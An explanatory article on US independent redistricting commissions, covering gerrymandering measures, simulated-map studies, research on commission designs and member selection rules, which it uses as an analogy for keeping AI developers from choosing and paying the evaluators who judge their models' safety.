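# What Independent Redistricting Commissions Teach About Separating AI Developers from the Judges of Their Safety

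## What is a redistricting commission, and what problem does it share with AI oversight?

Redistricting is the redrawing of election district boundaries. In the United States it normally happens every ten years, after the census, because people move and districts must have equal populations. Each member of the House of Representatives represents one district, so the 44 states with more than one member need a congressional map, and every state needs maps for its own legislature. A redistricting commission is a body outside the normal law-making process that draws these maps, recommends them, or takes over when the legislature cannot agree.

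Most American states do not leave congressional redistricting to a commission. DeSilver (2025), in *U.S. stands out globally in how it draws legislative districts*, counted 25 states in which the legislature alone draws the congressional map, nine in which a commission does, and ten in which the two share the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Redistricting Commissions for Congressional Districts* (2026) counts 11 states where a commission took the lead after the 2020 census. The counts seem to differ because DeSilver lists New York and Virginia, which have commissions, as sharing the work. In contrast to the American states, 29 of 42 democracies that elect all or much of their national legislature from single-member districts leave the drawing of districts mainly to a special commission or an election agency. Micronesia is the only country besides the United States where state legislatures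 draw the lines.

### The conflict of interest

Where there is no commission, a map usually passes like any other bill. According to Levitt's *Who draws the lines?*, a committee picked by the legislature's leaders typically writes the first draft, each chamber passes it by majority vote, and the governor signs or vetoes it. The legislators voting on the map will run in the districts it creates, or they belong to the same party as the members of Congress who will. Their votes may decide whether they or their party colleagues keep their jobs, and a judge with that kind of stake in a case would have to step aside.

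The governor's veto helps only if the governor is from the other party. When one party holds the governorship and both chambers, nobody with power over the map has a reason to object. Rudensky and Lo (2019) point out in *A Better Way to Draw Districts* that even a slim majority is then enough to control the map.

A gerrymander is a district map drawn to favour one party or to protect sitting politicians. The word comes from Massachusetts, where Governor Elbridge Gerry's party drew a long, winding district to its own advantage after the 1810 census. Opposition newspapers thought the outline looked like a salamander and named it the "Gerry-mander" (Ansolabehere and Kenny, 2024, *Redistricting Process Reform*). Protecting sitting politicians can suit both parties, since a Democrat and a Republican may each prefer a safe seat to a contested one.

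### How a gerrymander works

The mapmaker takes people's votes as given and chooses how to group them. Packing means putting as many of the other party's supporters as possible into a few districts, which that party then wins by large margins. Cracking means spreading its supporters thinly across many districts, so that they lose each one. Which technique works better depends on the group's share of the voters. Ansolabehere and Kenny explain that cracking works best against a group with a fifth of the voters, because the group then has a majority nowhere. If the group has half the voters, the mapmaker does better by packing.

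Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each. Party A and Party B have 250 supporters each, everyone votes, and Party A draws the map.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 50 | 200 |

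Party A has half the votes and four of the five seats. It packed 90 of Party B's supporters into District 5 and cracked the other 160 across the remaining districts, 40 to each. Party B could have drawn the reverse map with the same voters and won four seats, if those voters lived in convenient places.

The last two columns lead to the efficiency gap, a measure that Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015) proposed in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap*. A party wastes a vote when the vote goes to a losing candidate, or when it goes to a winner who already has enough to win, which in this example means 50. Party A wastes ten surplus votes in each district it wins and ten losing votes in District 5. Party B wastes 40 losing votes in each of four districts and 40 surplus votes in District 5. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two totals as a share of all votes:

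(200 − 50) ÷ 500 = 30%

A gap of zero favours neither party. A gap of 30% means that Party A won 30% more of the seats, or one and a half seats out of five, than it would have won if both parties had wasted the same number of votes. Strictly, a candidate needs 51 votes out of 100 to win, and Petry's *How the Efficiency Gap Works* uses that threshold, which gives a gap of 30.6%. In real districts with hundreds of thousands of voters, the choice of threshold makes no practical difference.

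Stephanopoulos and McGhee wanted courts to presume a map unconstitutional if its efficiency gap reached two seats for a congressional map, or 8% for a state's lower house, and looked likely to last. The federal courts never adopted the idea. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges cannot hear complaints of partisan gerrymandering. Opponents of gerrymandering could still go to state courts or try to change who draws the maps. In *Unlocking Fair Maps*, Wang, Andre and Vicuña count the ruling among the reasons for turning to commissions.

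The measure can change from one election to the next. Stephanopoulos and McGhee found many maps that favored one party on average over a decade but favored the other in at least one election. The measure also doesn't show why a map favors a party. If one party's voters are concentrated in cities, compact districts will pack them together even if the mapmaker doesn't intend it.

### Simulated maps

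Researchers separate geography from intent by having a computer draw thousands of alternative maps. The program starts from precincts, the smallest areas for which election results exist, and joins them into districts that follow the state's legal rules, without using any information about party. The researchers then apply the votes from past elections to every map, count the seats each party would have won, and see where the real map falls in the range. If it favours one party more than nearly all the simulated maps do, geography and the legal rules cannot explain the tilt. McCartan, Kenny and colleagues did this for the whole country in *Simulated redistricting plans for the analysis and evaluation of redistricting* (2022) and published 5,000 maps per state. Their Georgia maps had to have connected and fairly compact districts, with populations within 0.5% of equal and few split counties.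 The program also favoured maps that gave Black voters about as many chances to elect their preferred candidates as the real map did.

*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compared the congressional map that Ohio's commission adopted in October 2025 with 20,000 simulated maps. It used votes from the 2018 governor's race, in which Democrats won just under 48% of the two-party vote. With those votes, Democrats would win three of the 15 districts on the commission's map, but most commonly seven on the simulated maps. The paper also tested symmetry, meaning whether a given share of the vote earns the same number of seats whichever party receives it. Only four of the 20,000 simulated maps were less symmetric than the commission's.

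Democrats nevertheless won eight of the 15 seats on that map in November 2026, after a strong swing in their favour. Herschlag and colleagues think a large swing overcame a tilted map, and the seat counts from earlier elections support them. A party that spreads its voters thinly to win many districts can lose several at once in a bad year. Deciding which rules to build into the program is a harder problem for this kind of study. Ohio's mapmakers never stated their non-partisan priorities, so the researchers had to infer them from the official maps. They repeated the comparison with other settings and got similar results.

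### How a state makes a map

*Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in drawing a map. First, someone drafts it. In the 2020 round, the legislature did this in 29 states and a commission did it in 15. Others, most often the governor or the legislature, may then be able to block the draft, a step called a veto point. After a veto, the drafters usually try again. If that fails too, or if the drafters cannot agree or miss their deadline, a fallback rule determines who decides. In Virginia the decision passes to a court, and in Ohio, for congressional maps, it passes to a commission that acts as a backup to the legislature. Finally, opponents can challenge the finished map in court, and the judges may strike it down and order or draw another. Levitt's *National Summary* counts more than 295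 lawsuits over maps since the 2020 census.

A fallback rule can affect bargaining even in years when nobody uses it. *Redistricting Commissions* (Cain, 2012) gives the example of Connecticut, where a deadlock sends the map to a backup commission with members from both parties. When one party controls the legislature and the governorship, its leaders can warn their members that holding out for a better district may lose the party its control of the map.

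How a state redistricts depends on every step of the process, not only on who writes the first draft or who draws the final map. Michigan and New York both let a commission write the first draft, but the later steps differ. In Michigan, no politician can veto the commission's map, the commission gets a second try if it fails to agree, and opponents can sue in state court on the ground that the map favours a party. In New York, the commission could not agree on a single map after the 2020 census, so the legislature adopted its own. Republicans and civil rights groups attacked that map as a Democratic gerrymander, the state's highest court struck it down in 2022, and an expert appointed by the court drew the replacement.

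### Types of commission

Cain separates two things that the word "independent" tends to blur, which are whether a commission's members are at a distance from elected politicians and whether it can put its map into force without the legislature's consent. A citizen commission is independent in both ways. A politician commission consists of officeholders, or of people they appoint freely, but it can also act without the legislature. An advisory commission proposes maps that the legislature may reject or replace, whoever its members are.

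| Type | Who sits on it | Can the legislature reject the map? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen commission | People who hold no political office | No | California, Colorado, Michigan |
| Politician commission | Officeholders or people they appoint freely | No | Hawaii, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Advisory commission | Varies by state | Yes | Iowa, Maine, Utah |

Ohio's commission of politicians draws the state legislative districts, but it takes up the congressional map only when the legislature fails to pass one with enough support from both parties.

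Some states, such as New York, are hard to classify. Levitt counts New York's commission as independent, and Ansolabehere and Kenny call it truly independent. Wang and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Common Cause, object that politicians appoint its members and legislators keep final control. The events of 2022 support the objection, and because the legislature can override the commission, New York is closer to the advisory group than to Michigan.

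Iowa poses the opposite problem. Non-partisan civil servants draw its maps, and by Cain's account the legislature must reject their proposals three times before it can substitute a map entirely its own. As of 2012, when Cain was writing, the legislature had largely accepted their maps. Cain doubted that anyone could tell whether the procedure was the reason, since Iowa also has few voting-rights disputes and a fairly cooperative political culture.

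### Design features and capture

A commission's type determines little on its own, so a comparison between states has to look at how each commission works, especially four design features. Selection covers who picks the members and who is barred from serving. Michigan draws names by lot, while in Washington State party leaders in the legislature make the appointments. Partisan balance is the number of seats for each party and for independents, and the number of votes needed to adopt a map. Openness is how much of the work, including any lobbying of members, must happen in public. Exposure to lawsuits depends on who may sue over a map, on what grounds, and what a court can do about it.

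Reformers mainly fear capture, in which a body meant to be independent serves the interests of the people it exists to constrain. Bribery is the crudest method, but Rudensky and Lo warn that legislators can also use a commission's budget as a reward or a threat, and that hired consultants may be loyal to a party. Members may also share the outlook of whoever appointed them. Capture is harder to spot than deadlock or an open override by the legislature, because a captured commission keeps meeting and producing maps. An unusually lopsided map is one warning sign, so it is useful to have a neutral benchmark, such as simulated maps, for comparison.

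### The parallel with AI

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They and the public need to know how dangerous a model might be before its release. A safety evaluation tries to find this out by testing the AI system or auditing the developer's safety practices. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, to learn how much it could help a real attacker, or try to talk it into ignoring its safeguards. An evaluator is an outside organisation that does this work.

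An AI developer has a stake in the results of its safety evaluations, much as a legislator has a stake in a district map. A bad result can delay a product, add expensive safeguards or alarm customers and regulators. Using an outside evaluator only partly solves this if the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides what it gets to see, as developers still largely do. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy, which can lead to capture. Similarly, a legislature that appointed its own redistricting commission, set its budget and controlled its access to census data would give up little control over the map. Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer usually has only an advisory role, as some commissions do, because it reports its findings and the developer decides whether to release the model.

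## Do commissions draw fairer maps than politicians?

On average, commissions have drawn fairer maps than politicians. After the 2020 census, parties that controlled redistricting nearly always gave themselves an advantage, while commission maps on average favoured neither party. It is less clear how much of this difference the commissions caused, and researchers have not managed to separate the effects of their different design features.

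A "fair" map can mean an unbiased one or a competitive one. A biased map gives one party more seats than the other would get for the same votes. A competitive map has many districts that either party could win. In an evenly divided state, a map with five safe seats for each party is unbiased but not competitive, so most studies measure the two separately.

### The maps of 2022

Christopher Warshaw, Eric McGhee and Michal Migurski compared the maps for the 2022 elections in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. Their main measure was the efficiency gap, which McGhee co-created. Politicians had drawn the congressional map in 33 states and commissions in ten. They left out states with only one or two districts, where bias is hard to measure.

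Maps drawn by either party had an average efficiency gap of about 10% in that party's favour. For maps drawn by commissions, courts and divided governments, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. Warshaw and his co-authors found the same pattern when they compared the new maps with those of 2011 and with thousands of simulated maps. Commissions also drew competitive congressional districts about 10 percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, though the difference was only about 2.5 points for state legislative districts.

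The average can be near zero even when individual commission maps favor a party, because a Democratic lean in one map cancels out an equal Republican lean in another. The result for divided governments suggests that a state can avoid the worst maps without a commission, as long as no single party controls every step. Unlike a commission, though, a divided government can end at the next election.

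The comparison is between different states at one point in time, and states with commissions may differ from the others in ways that affect their maps. For example, many medium-sized and large Democratic states have adopted reforms. The comparison also covers only the first maps drawn after the census, and North Carolina and Texas have drawn new ones since, according to a researcher interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Will partisan redistricting tip Congress*.

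### Commission maps that still leaned

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, estimated how many seats each party could expect in each state on the real map and on the simulated ones. In 20 of the 44 states, the gap was too large to put down to chance. Legislatures drew most of the biased maps. The Texas legislature's map gave Republicans about two extra expected seats, and the Illinois legislature's gave Democrats slightly less than two.

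Commission maps also favoured Democrats in Michigan and Republicans in Iowa. Kenny and colleagues don't call either map a gerrymander, because no party drew them, but they conclude that commission maps are not free of bias.

Part of the Democratic lean in Michigan's map may come from how the simulations were set up. Michigan's rules require the commission to draw a map that is fair to both parties. The simulations left that rule out because partisan fairness can be measured in several ways and the rules don't specify one. A commission that tried to offset the clustering of Democratic voters in cities would draw a map more Democratic than the simulated ones, even if its members didn't want to help Democrats.

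Iowa's Republican legislature rejected the first map that the state's non-partisan staff proposed, then adopted their second, which favoured Republicans. McCartan and colleagues describe the case in *Supplementary Materials for “Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors”* (2026), where they explain how they scored each state's procedure.

### Turning a procedure into a score

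The most ambitious study of the question is based on that scoring. McCartan and colleagues tried to measure how much control the whole procedure gives a party, not only who draws the map. A draft circulated in February 2025, and the *American Political Science Review* published a revised version with different numbers in 2026.

The researchers recorded 14 features of 87 state procedures, 43 from the 2010 round and 44 from the 2020 round, when Montana had gained a second district. The features cover every step from the first draft to review by state courts, and which party controls the body responsible. The procedures contained 58 different combinations of features, 41 of which occurred only once. That left too few similar cases to compare combinations, so the researchers reduced each procedure to a single number, its leeway, which measures how far a party could tilt the final map.

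To calculate leeway, they treat redistricting as a game between the Democratic and Republican parties. Each possible map has a bias from −4 (most Democratic) to +4 (most Republican). Each party tries to move the final map as far as possible in its own direction, and whatever one party gains, the other loses. A party chooses the best available move at each step it controls. When neither party controls a step, as with a court or a non-partisan commission, the researchers assume a probability for each outcome.

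They solve the game backwards, because a party can't decide whether to accept a map until it knows what would happen if it refused. The supplement works through Alabama, where Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship:

1. The last decision is the governor's, on the legislature's second map. If she vetoes it, the courts draw a map with an expected bias of about +0.5. She therefore accepts anything more Republican than that.
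2. The legislature can predict her choice, so it proposes a second map with a bias of +4. Opponents might still win a case under the Voting Rights Act, a federal law that protects minority voters. Allowing for that risk, the expected bias of the final map is +2.84.
3. In the first round, the governor knows that a veto leads to an expected bias of +2.84, so she has no reason to accept anything less Republican.
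4. The legislature can therefore propose any first map it likes. The expected result is +2.84 in every case, and this is Alabama's score.

A Democratic governor would have preferred the courts' map to one at +4, and her veto would have moved the expected outcome much closer to zero.

The answers depend on 19 assumed quantities, such as the chance that a court steps in. The researchers drew 200 sets of values from plausible ranges and averaged the results. The ranking of the states hardly changed from one set to another.

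They calculate leeway in two ways. Realised leeway uses the parties that held each office at the time. Maximum leeway assumes a single party holds every partisan office, so it measures how well the rules would hold up in the worst case.

### Michigan and Iowa on the leeway scale

In the 2010 redistricting round, Michigan's Republicans controlled the legislature and the governorship, and the state's maximum leeway was close to 4, the top of the scale. After voters approved a commission in 2018, politicians no longer had any say over the map. Even a deadlock among the commission's members would have led only to a random choice among plans, so Michigan's maximum leeway fell to zero. Given the parties that actually held office, the expected bias was −0.03, or practically neutral.

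Michigan's score follows largely from the researchers' assumption that a non-partisan body's first proposal has a bias of zero, because nobody with a party interest acts after that in Michigan. The score therefore shows that politicians had lost control of the map, but it can't show that the commission drew a neutral one. The comparison with simulated maps suggests that the map wasn't quite neutral.

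Iowa's leeway score is at the Republican extreme in both rounds, alongside those of Wisconsin, Kansas, Utah and Nebraska, even though civil servants draft its maps. Republicans held the legislature and the governorship, and the score reflects the legislature's power to override the civil servants, which it has mostly chosen not to use. The score is based on the written rules and who holds office, and it leaves out political customs that may restrain the people in power.

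When the researchers checked their scores against the actual maps, states whose scores leaned more Republican did tend to have maps that favoured Republicans. The game was less good at predicting which institution would draw the final map. Adding up the correct predictions in the researchers' table gives about 55 of the 87 cases. The main error was predicting too many court-drawn maps, including about 20 of the 47 that legislatures actually drew. McCartan and colleagues think this error makes leeway look at most slightly too low in states whose courts review maps. When they made court intervention much less likely, the scores moved by only about 0.1.

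### Comparing two rounds of redistricting

A state's leeway shows what its parties could do. To find out how leeway affects real maps, the researchers measured how much maps changed between the 2010 and 2020 rounds in states that had reformed their procedures, then subtracted the change in similar states that hadn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

They also allowed for voters who had moved or changed their minds. Michigan became more Republican over the decade and Georgia became more Democratic, which would have altered their election results under any map. So for each state and each round, the researchers took the number of Republican seats expected on the real map and subtracted the average on the simulated maps. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

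| State | Extra Republican seats, 2010 round | Extra Republican seats, 2020 round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a commission | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Kept its old procedure | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Both states' maps became less Republican relative to the simulated ones. The second state's change is an estimate of what would have happened in the first without a commission, so subtracting it from the first state's change gives the estimated effect of the reform, −0.9 − (−0.2) = −0.7 seats.

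The full analysis uses how much each state's leeway changed, instead of simply dividing states into reformed and unreformed. It also adjusts for other differences between states, including past presidential vote, number of districts, record of corruption convictions and whether citizens can put laws on the ballot.

### How large is the effect?

The main results are for a four-point fall in leeway, roughly Michigan's change. The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value under the statistical model.

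| Estimated effect of four points less leeway | Draft of 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the gap between real and simulated maps, in seats | 0.5 (−0.006 to 1.040) | 0.6 (0.06 to 1.20) |
| Share of seats that are competitive, starting from 25% | 38% (24% to 51%) | 43% (28% to 58%) |

The published article's introduction still gives the draft's figures of 0.5 and 38%, but its results section has the newer ones.

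About half a seat is a substantial effect, since a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. The evidence that the effect exists is moderate. The published interval for bias just excludes zero, after just including it in the draft. A more flexible statistical model than the main one found smaller effects in the same direction. For Michigan, the published estimate is about 1.25 fewer Republican seats, with an interval from 2.4 fewer to 0.5 more.

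These estimates rest on few cases. Maximum leeway changed in only eight states between the two rounds: Colorado, Michigan, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. In New Mexico, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, the change came from litigation that clarified the state's rules, not from a new commission. Only the other five states provide direct evidence on commissions, and in Ohio the commission was only a backup for the legislature.

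### Did the reforms cause the change?

States choose whether to reform, so reform may coincide with other changes that would have produced fairer maps anyway. The method accounts for differences between states that stay constant over the decade, but it fails if reformed states were already moving in a different direction from the others.

The usual check is whether the two groups of states moved in parallel before the reforms. The researchers couldn't do this because there are no public precinct results from which to simulate maps for the 2000 round. Instead, they applied the same method to the presidential vote after each census, which redistricting shouldn't affect, and found almost no effect. This makes it less likely that a general political shift in the reformed states explains the results, but it doesn't rule out a shift that affected only mapmaking.

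McCartan and colleagues add that citizens' groups, not the legislators who draw maps, usually lead campaigns for reform. They argue that a state's adoption of a commission is therefore weak evidence of what its legislature would have done next. This is reasonable, but an extreme gerrymander also gives citizens a good reason to campaign. An extreme map has plenty of room to become milder in the next round, so some of the improvement might have happened without reform.

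The adjustment for geography may push the estimates in the other direction. The simulated maps follow each state's legal criteria, including any new ones, so the estimates leave out any improvement that comes from changing the criteria. The researchers consider this a small problem, since few states changed their criteria and earlier work found little effect on party outcomes.

### Three designs applied to the whole country

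McCartan and colleagues then asked what would happen if every state adopted Michigan's, Ohio's or New York's procedure while the same parties stayed in office. All three procedures involve a commission, but they give politicians different amounts of control. The last two columns show how many more House seats Democrats would win nationwide.

| Design | Who drafts the map | Politicians who can veto it | Fallback rule | Draft of 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
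|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Commission | None | The commission | 22 (7.4 to 38.3) | 7.8 (2.1 to 13.9) |
| Ohio | Legislature, with support from both parties | Governor | Bipartisan commission, then the majority party | 8.2 (1.1 to 15.2) | 6.0 (1.8 to 10.7) |
| New York | Commission | Legislature and governor | Legislature | 5.9 (−0.39 to 12.02) | 3.0 (−0.17 to 6.60) |

Democrats gain under all three designs because the existing maps favour Republicans overall, partly through gerrymandering and partly because of where voters live. Under fairer maps, Democrats would lose seats in Illinois and gain them in Texas, and the totals are the net result of such changes. With a different distribution of voters, the same reforms could help Republicans.

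New York's design does worst. A commission drafts the map, but if its proposals fail, the legislature draws the map itself. A party that controls the legislature has little reason to accept a neutral proposal unless it fears that a court will strike down its own map. It can veto the first proposal and wait, keeping most of the control it had before the reform. In Michigan, no party can reject the commission's map, and a deadlock doesn't return the decision to politicians.

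The researchers recorded all three states as allowing state courts to review maps for partisan bias in the 2020 round, so lawsuits don't explain the ranking. The designs differ in who drafts the map, who can veto it and what happens after a deadlock.

The researchers assume part of this result. In their game, if a party vetoes a non-partisan commission's first map, the second map shifts towards that party. The typical shift is 0.65 points if the party holds both vetoes, and half as much if it holds one. They justify this with the Iowa case, in which the staff's second proposal favoured the Republicans who had rejected the first. The assumption is plausible, but it means that some of the harm the study attributes to vetoes comes from the assumption itself. The study supports the claim that politicians' vetoes weaken a commission, but it does not independently measure how much a veto changes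 a commission's behaviour.

The researchers are more than 99% confident that Ohio's design ranks above New York's, even though Ohio's legislature writes the first draft. In Ohio, the majority party needs votes from the other party to pass a lasting map, whereas in New York a party with enough seats can override the commission alone. Requiring politicians to get their opponents' consent may limit a party more than having a non-partisan body whose work the party can discard. However, Ohio's commission can pass a shorter-lived map without votes from the other party.

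The size of the gap between the designs is uncertain. Between the draft and the published version, the estimate for Michigan's design fell from 22 seats to 7.8, and its lead over Ohio's shrank from about 14 seats to less than two. Confidence that Michigan's design does better than Ohio's fell from more than 99% to 91%, though the order of the three designs stayed the same. McCartan and colleagues describe the exercise as exploratory because it applies what happened in a handful of states to the whole country.

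The three designs differ much less on competition. For each additional percentage point of the national vote, Democrats would gain about 8.3 seats under Michigan's or Ohio's design and 8.1 under New York's. Taking vetoes away from politicians therefore affects which party a map favors more than how strongly the map responds to voters.

### Do commissions make elections more competitive?

Evidence on competition has been more mixed than evidence on bias. McCartan and colleagues list several studies that found that reform had little or no effect on outcomes such as competition and bias, including Cottrill (2012), Seabrook (2017), and Henderson, Hamel and Goldzimer (2018). Other studies found fairer maps after reform.

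Nelson's *Independent Redistricting Commissions Are Associated with More Competitive Elections* uses data on House districts from 1982 to 2018. Earlier work had often grouped all commissions together, but Nelson separated independent commissions from political ones, which are roughly the politician commissions. Both types were associated with more competitive elections than legislatures were. The appendix gives the results before any adjustment for other differences. If its coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, about 11% of races were competitive in districts drawn by legislatures, compared with about 15% under political commissions and 18% under independent ones.

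Nelson reports that the adjusted results are consistent with the raw figures. The difference between the two types of commission is small compared with the margins of error, so the raw figures don't establish that independent commissions do better than political ones. Courts also produced a higher share of competitive races than legislatures, about 14%. As with the efficiency gap in 2022, some of the benefit may come from taking the map away from a single party, whoever draws it instead.

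Geography limits what any mapmaker can do. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, counted the districts where they expected the two parties to finish within five percentage points of each other:

| Highly competitive House districts | 2010 round | 2020 round |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maps | 67 | 50 |
| Real maps | 47 | 34 |

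Real maps had 20 fewer competitive districts than neutral ones in the 2010 round and 16 fewer in the 2020 round. Even neutral mapmaking would have produced 17 fewer competitive districts after 2020 than after 2010, because cities became more Democratic and rural areas more Republican. A commission that took over in 2020 could therefore have drawn fewer competitive districts than the legislature before it and still have done a better job. Many studies did not adjust for changes in where each party's voters live, which may explain some of the weaker findings.

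These counts are not comparable with the rise from 25% to 43% that McCartan and colleagues estimate, because their measure gives each district partial credit according to how evenly it splits. An evenly split district counts as one competitive seat, and a district that splits 60 to 40 counts as 0.14. So their 43% doesn't mean that nearly half of all races would be toss-ups.

A commission's legal instructions may matter as well. Colorado requires its mapmakers to maximise the number of competitive districts. If Colorado has closer races than a state whose legislature draws the map, the cause could be that rule, the commission or both.

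### Why no single feature stands out

Michigan's reform replaced the people who draft the map, removed the governor's veto, changed the fallback rule and opened the map to lawsuits over partisan bias, all at once. So we can't tell which change caused the state's improvement, and no other state changed just one of these things while everything else stayed the same. North Carolina comes fairly close, because a Republican legislature drew the first map in both rounds and the governor had no veto in either. By the second round, state courts had become clearly open to complaints of partisan bias, but control of the state supreme court had also passed from Republicans to Democrats.

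The leeway score doesn't solve the problem, because it combines all the features into one number and so assumes that two procedures with the same score have the same effect on maps, however different their rules. The researchers tested this assumption by adding some of the individual features back into the analysis, and found no statistically detectable change in the estimates. But with only 43 states and many added variables, the test could have detected only large differences.

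The score's 14 items do not include how members get their seats, how many votes a commission needs to adopt a map, or whether it works in public. The researchers also classify a body as non-partisan if its members come from either a non-partisan or an explicitly bipartisan process, which puts the politician commissions of New Jersey and Hawaii in the same category as California's citizen commission. Their results therefore can't show whether choosing members by lot works better than letting party leaders appoint them, or whether open meetings make capture harder. The evidence on those questions comes from the records of individual commissions.

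## How should members be chosen, and who must be kept out?

If politicians can freely choose a commission's members, they can choose people who will draw the map they want. Most designs therefore limit party leaders' role, some much more than others. Cain's 2012 article arranges the options on a scale of five degrees of separation. *How Independent is Too Independent?* (Torchinsky and Polio, 2022), a critique of commissions by two election lawyers, uses the same scale.

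In the first degree, legislators share the commission with other people. In the second, statewide elected officials replace the legislators. In the third, legislative leaders appoint ordinary citizens, as in Washington State. In the fourth, leaders must choose from a list that a politically balanced body has drawn up, as in Arizona. In the fifth, leaders can only strike names from a list, as in California and Michigan. Colorado combines elements of the fourth and fifth.

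### California

The selection process for the 2020 round ran for more than a year. The California Government Code, in *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021), lays down these steps:

1. The State Auditor invites applications from all registered voters and removes people with conflicts of interest.
2. The Auditor draws three professional auditors by lot to form a screening panel. One must be a Democrat, one a Republican and one neither.
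3. The panel chooses 60 finalists, 20 from each of the same three groups, for their analytical skills, impartiality and appreciation of the state's diversity. Until it hands over the list, its members may not discuss the applicants with legislators.
4. The majority and minority leaders of both chambers may each strike up to two names from each group. At least 36 finalists remain.
5. The Auditor draws the first eight commissioners by lot: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others.
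6. Those eight choose the last six from the remaining finalists, two from each group. The choice needs five votes, including two Democrats, two Republicans and one other member.

California's commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party. For 2020, the panel was scheduled to interview 120 applicants before choosing 60, according to the California State Auditor's *2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Application & Selection Process*.

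### Michigan

Michigan relies far more on chance. The Michigan Constitution, in *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts*, requires the secretary of state to mail application forms to 10,000 registered voters picked at random. Anyone else eligible can also apply. The mailings continue until they produce at least 30 qualified applicants from each major party and 40 from neither.

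The secretary of state then draws 200 finalists at random, 60 from each major party and 80 others. People who answered a mailing fill half the places in each group, if enough of them apply. The four legislative leaders may each strike up to five names from any group. A second draw picks four Democrats, four Republicans and five others from those who remain.

The secretary of state rejects incomplete forms and ineligible applicants, relying only on what the applicants wrote. Nobody interviews the applicants or judges their ability.

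### Colorado

Colorado has one commission for congressional districts and another for state legislative districts. The rules for the legislative commission appear in the state's *Constitutional Provisions Regarding the Colorado Independent Legislative Redistricting Commission*.

Non-partisan staff first check every applicant's eligibility against public records and publish their findings. A panel of three retired judges then randomly selects up to 1,050 eligible applicants. The judges narrow these to 150, with 50 from each major party and 50 who belong to no party. They then randomly select six of the 12 commissioners from that group.

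For four of the other seats, each of the four party leaders in the legislature names ten applicants, and the judges choose one from each list. The judges also pick two more unaffiliated members from the people in the first draw. The full commission has four Democrats, four Republicans and four unaffiliated members. All three judges must agree on each choice, and no two judges may belong to the same party.

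### Arizona

Arizona's commission has only five members and uses no lottery. Under the Arizona Constitution, the Commission on Appellate Court Appointments, which normally screens candidates for judgeships, nominates 25 people, ten from each major party and five from neither. The speaker of the state House, the House minority leader, the Senate president and the Senate minority leader then appoint one member each, in that order.

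Those four choose the fifth member, who becomes the chair and may not belong to any party already on the commission. The choice needs three of their four votes. If they can't agree within 15 days, the nominating commission chooses the chair.

| | California | Michigan | Colorado (state legislature) | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Who judges applicants' ability | Three auditors | Nobody | Three retired judges | The judicial nominating commission |
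| What legislative leaders can do | Strike up to 24 of 60 finalists | Strike up to 20 of 200 finalists | List ten people each for four seats | Appoint four members |
| Seats filled by lot | 8 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Seats filled by other commissioners | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### What each step prevents

Screening removes people with obvious conflicts of interest and, except in Michigan, people who seem unsuited to the work. It also gives power to the screeners, so it matters how they are chosen. California picks its auditors by lot. Colorado starts with the judges who retired most recently, which leaves the chief justice little choice. In Arizona, the governor appoints 15 of the nominating commission's 16 members with the Senate's consent, but no party may hold more than eight of those 15 seats.

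Letting party leaders strike finalists makes use of what they know about their opponents. A Republican leader has good reason to find out whether a supposed independent has spent years helping Democrats, which an auditor may miss. But a leader who strikes a name can't choose the replacement. If both parties get the same number of strikes, the strikes also tend to cancel out. If ten of California's 20 independent finalists lean towards each party, and each party uses its four strikes on the other side's sympathisers, six of each remain. However, leaders can also strike capable people who might resist pressure.

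Rudensky and Lo point out that members chosen by lottery don't owe their seats to anyone. A lottery also makes it harder to fill a commission with allies. A political consultant quoted in KQED's *California Models How to Banish Gerrymandering and Why That's So Hard* thought it would be nearly impossible to get a significant number of allies onto California's commission. A lottery among qualified AI evaluators could similarly stop developers from choosing their own judges.

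Random selection can produce an unrepresentative commission, especially a small one, so Michigan weights its draw to make the finalists resemble the state's population. The draw is still random, although Torchinsky and Polio say it is unclear how a selection can be both random and weighted. Some applicants have a higher chance than others, as if they held more tickets, but nobody decides who is selected.

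Letting members choose some of their colleagues can also correct imbalances left by a random draw. California's first eight commissioners must choose the last six with the state's diversity in mind. Because the choice needs votes from all three groups, one party can't use it to gain an advantage. Arizona's four party appointees instead choose the person who will break ties between them.

### Who may not serve

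All four states exclude people with recent political jobs, but they require different waiting periods before someone can serve. The table shows these periods in years.

| | California | Michigan | Colorado (state legislature) | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Party officers | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Lobbyists | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Legislators' staff | 10 | 6 | 3 | No rule |
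| Relatives of these people | Immediate family, including in-laws | Parents, children and spouses | No rule | No rule |

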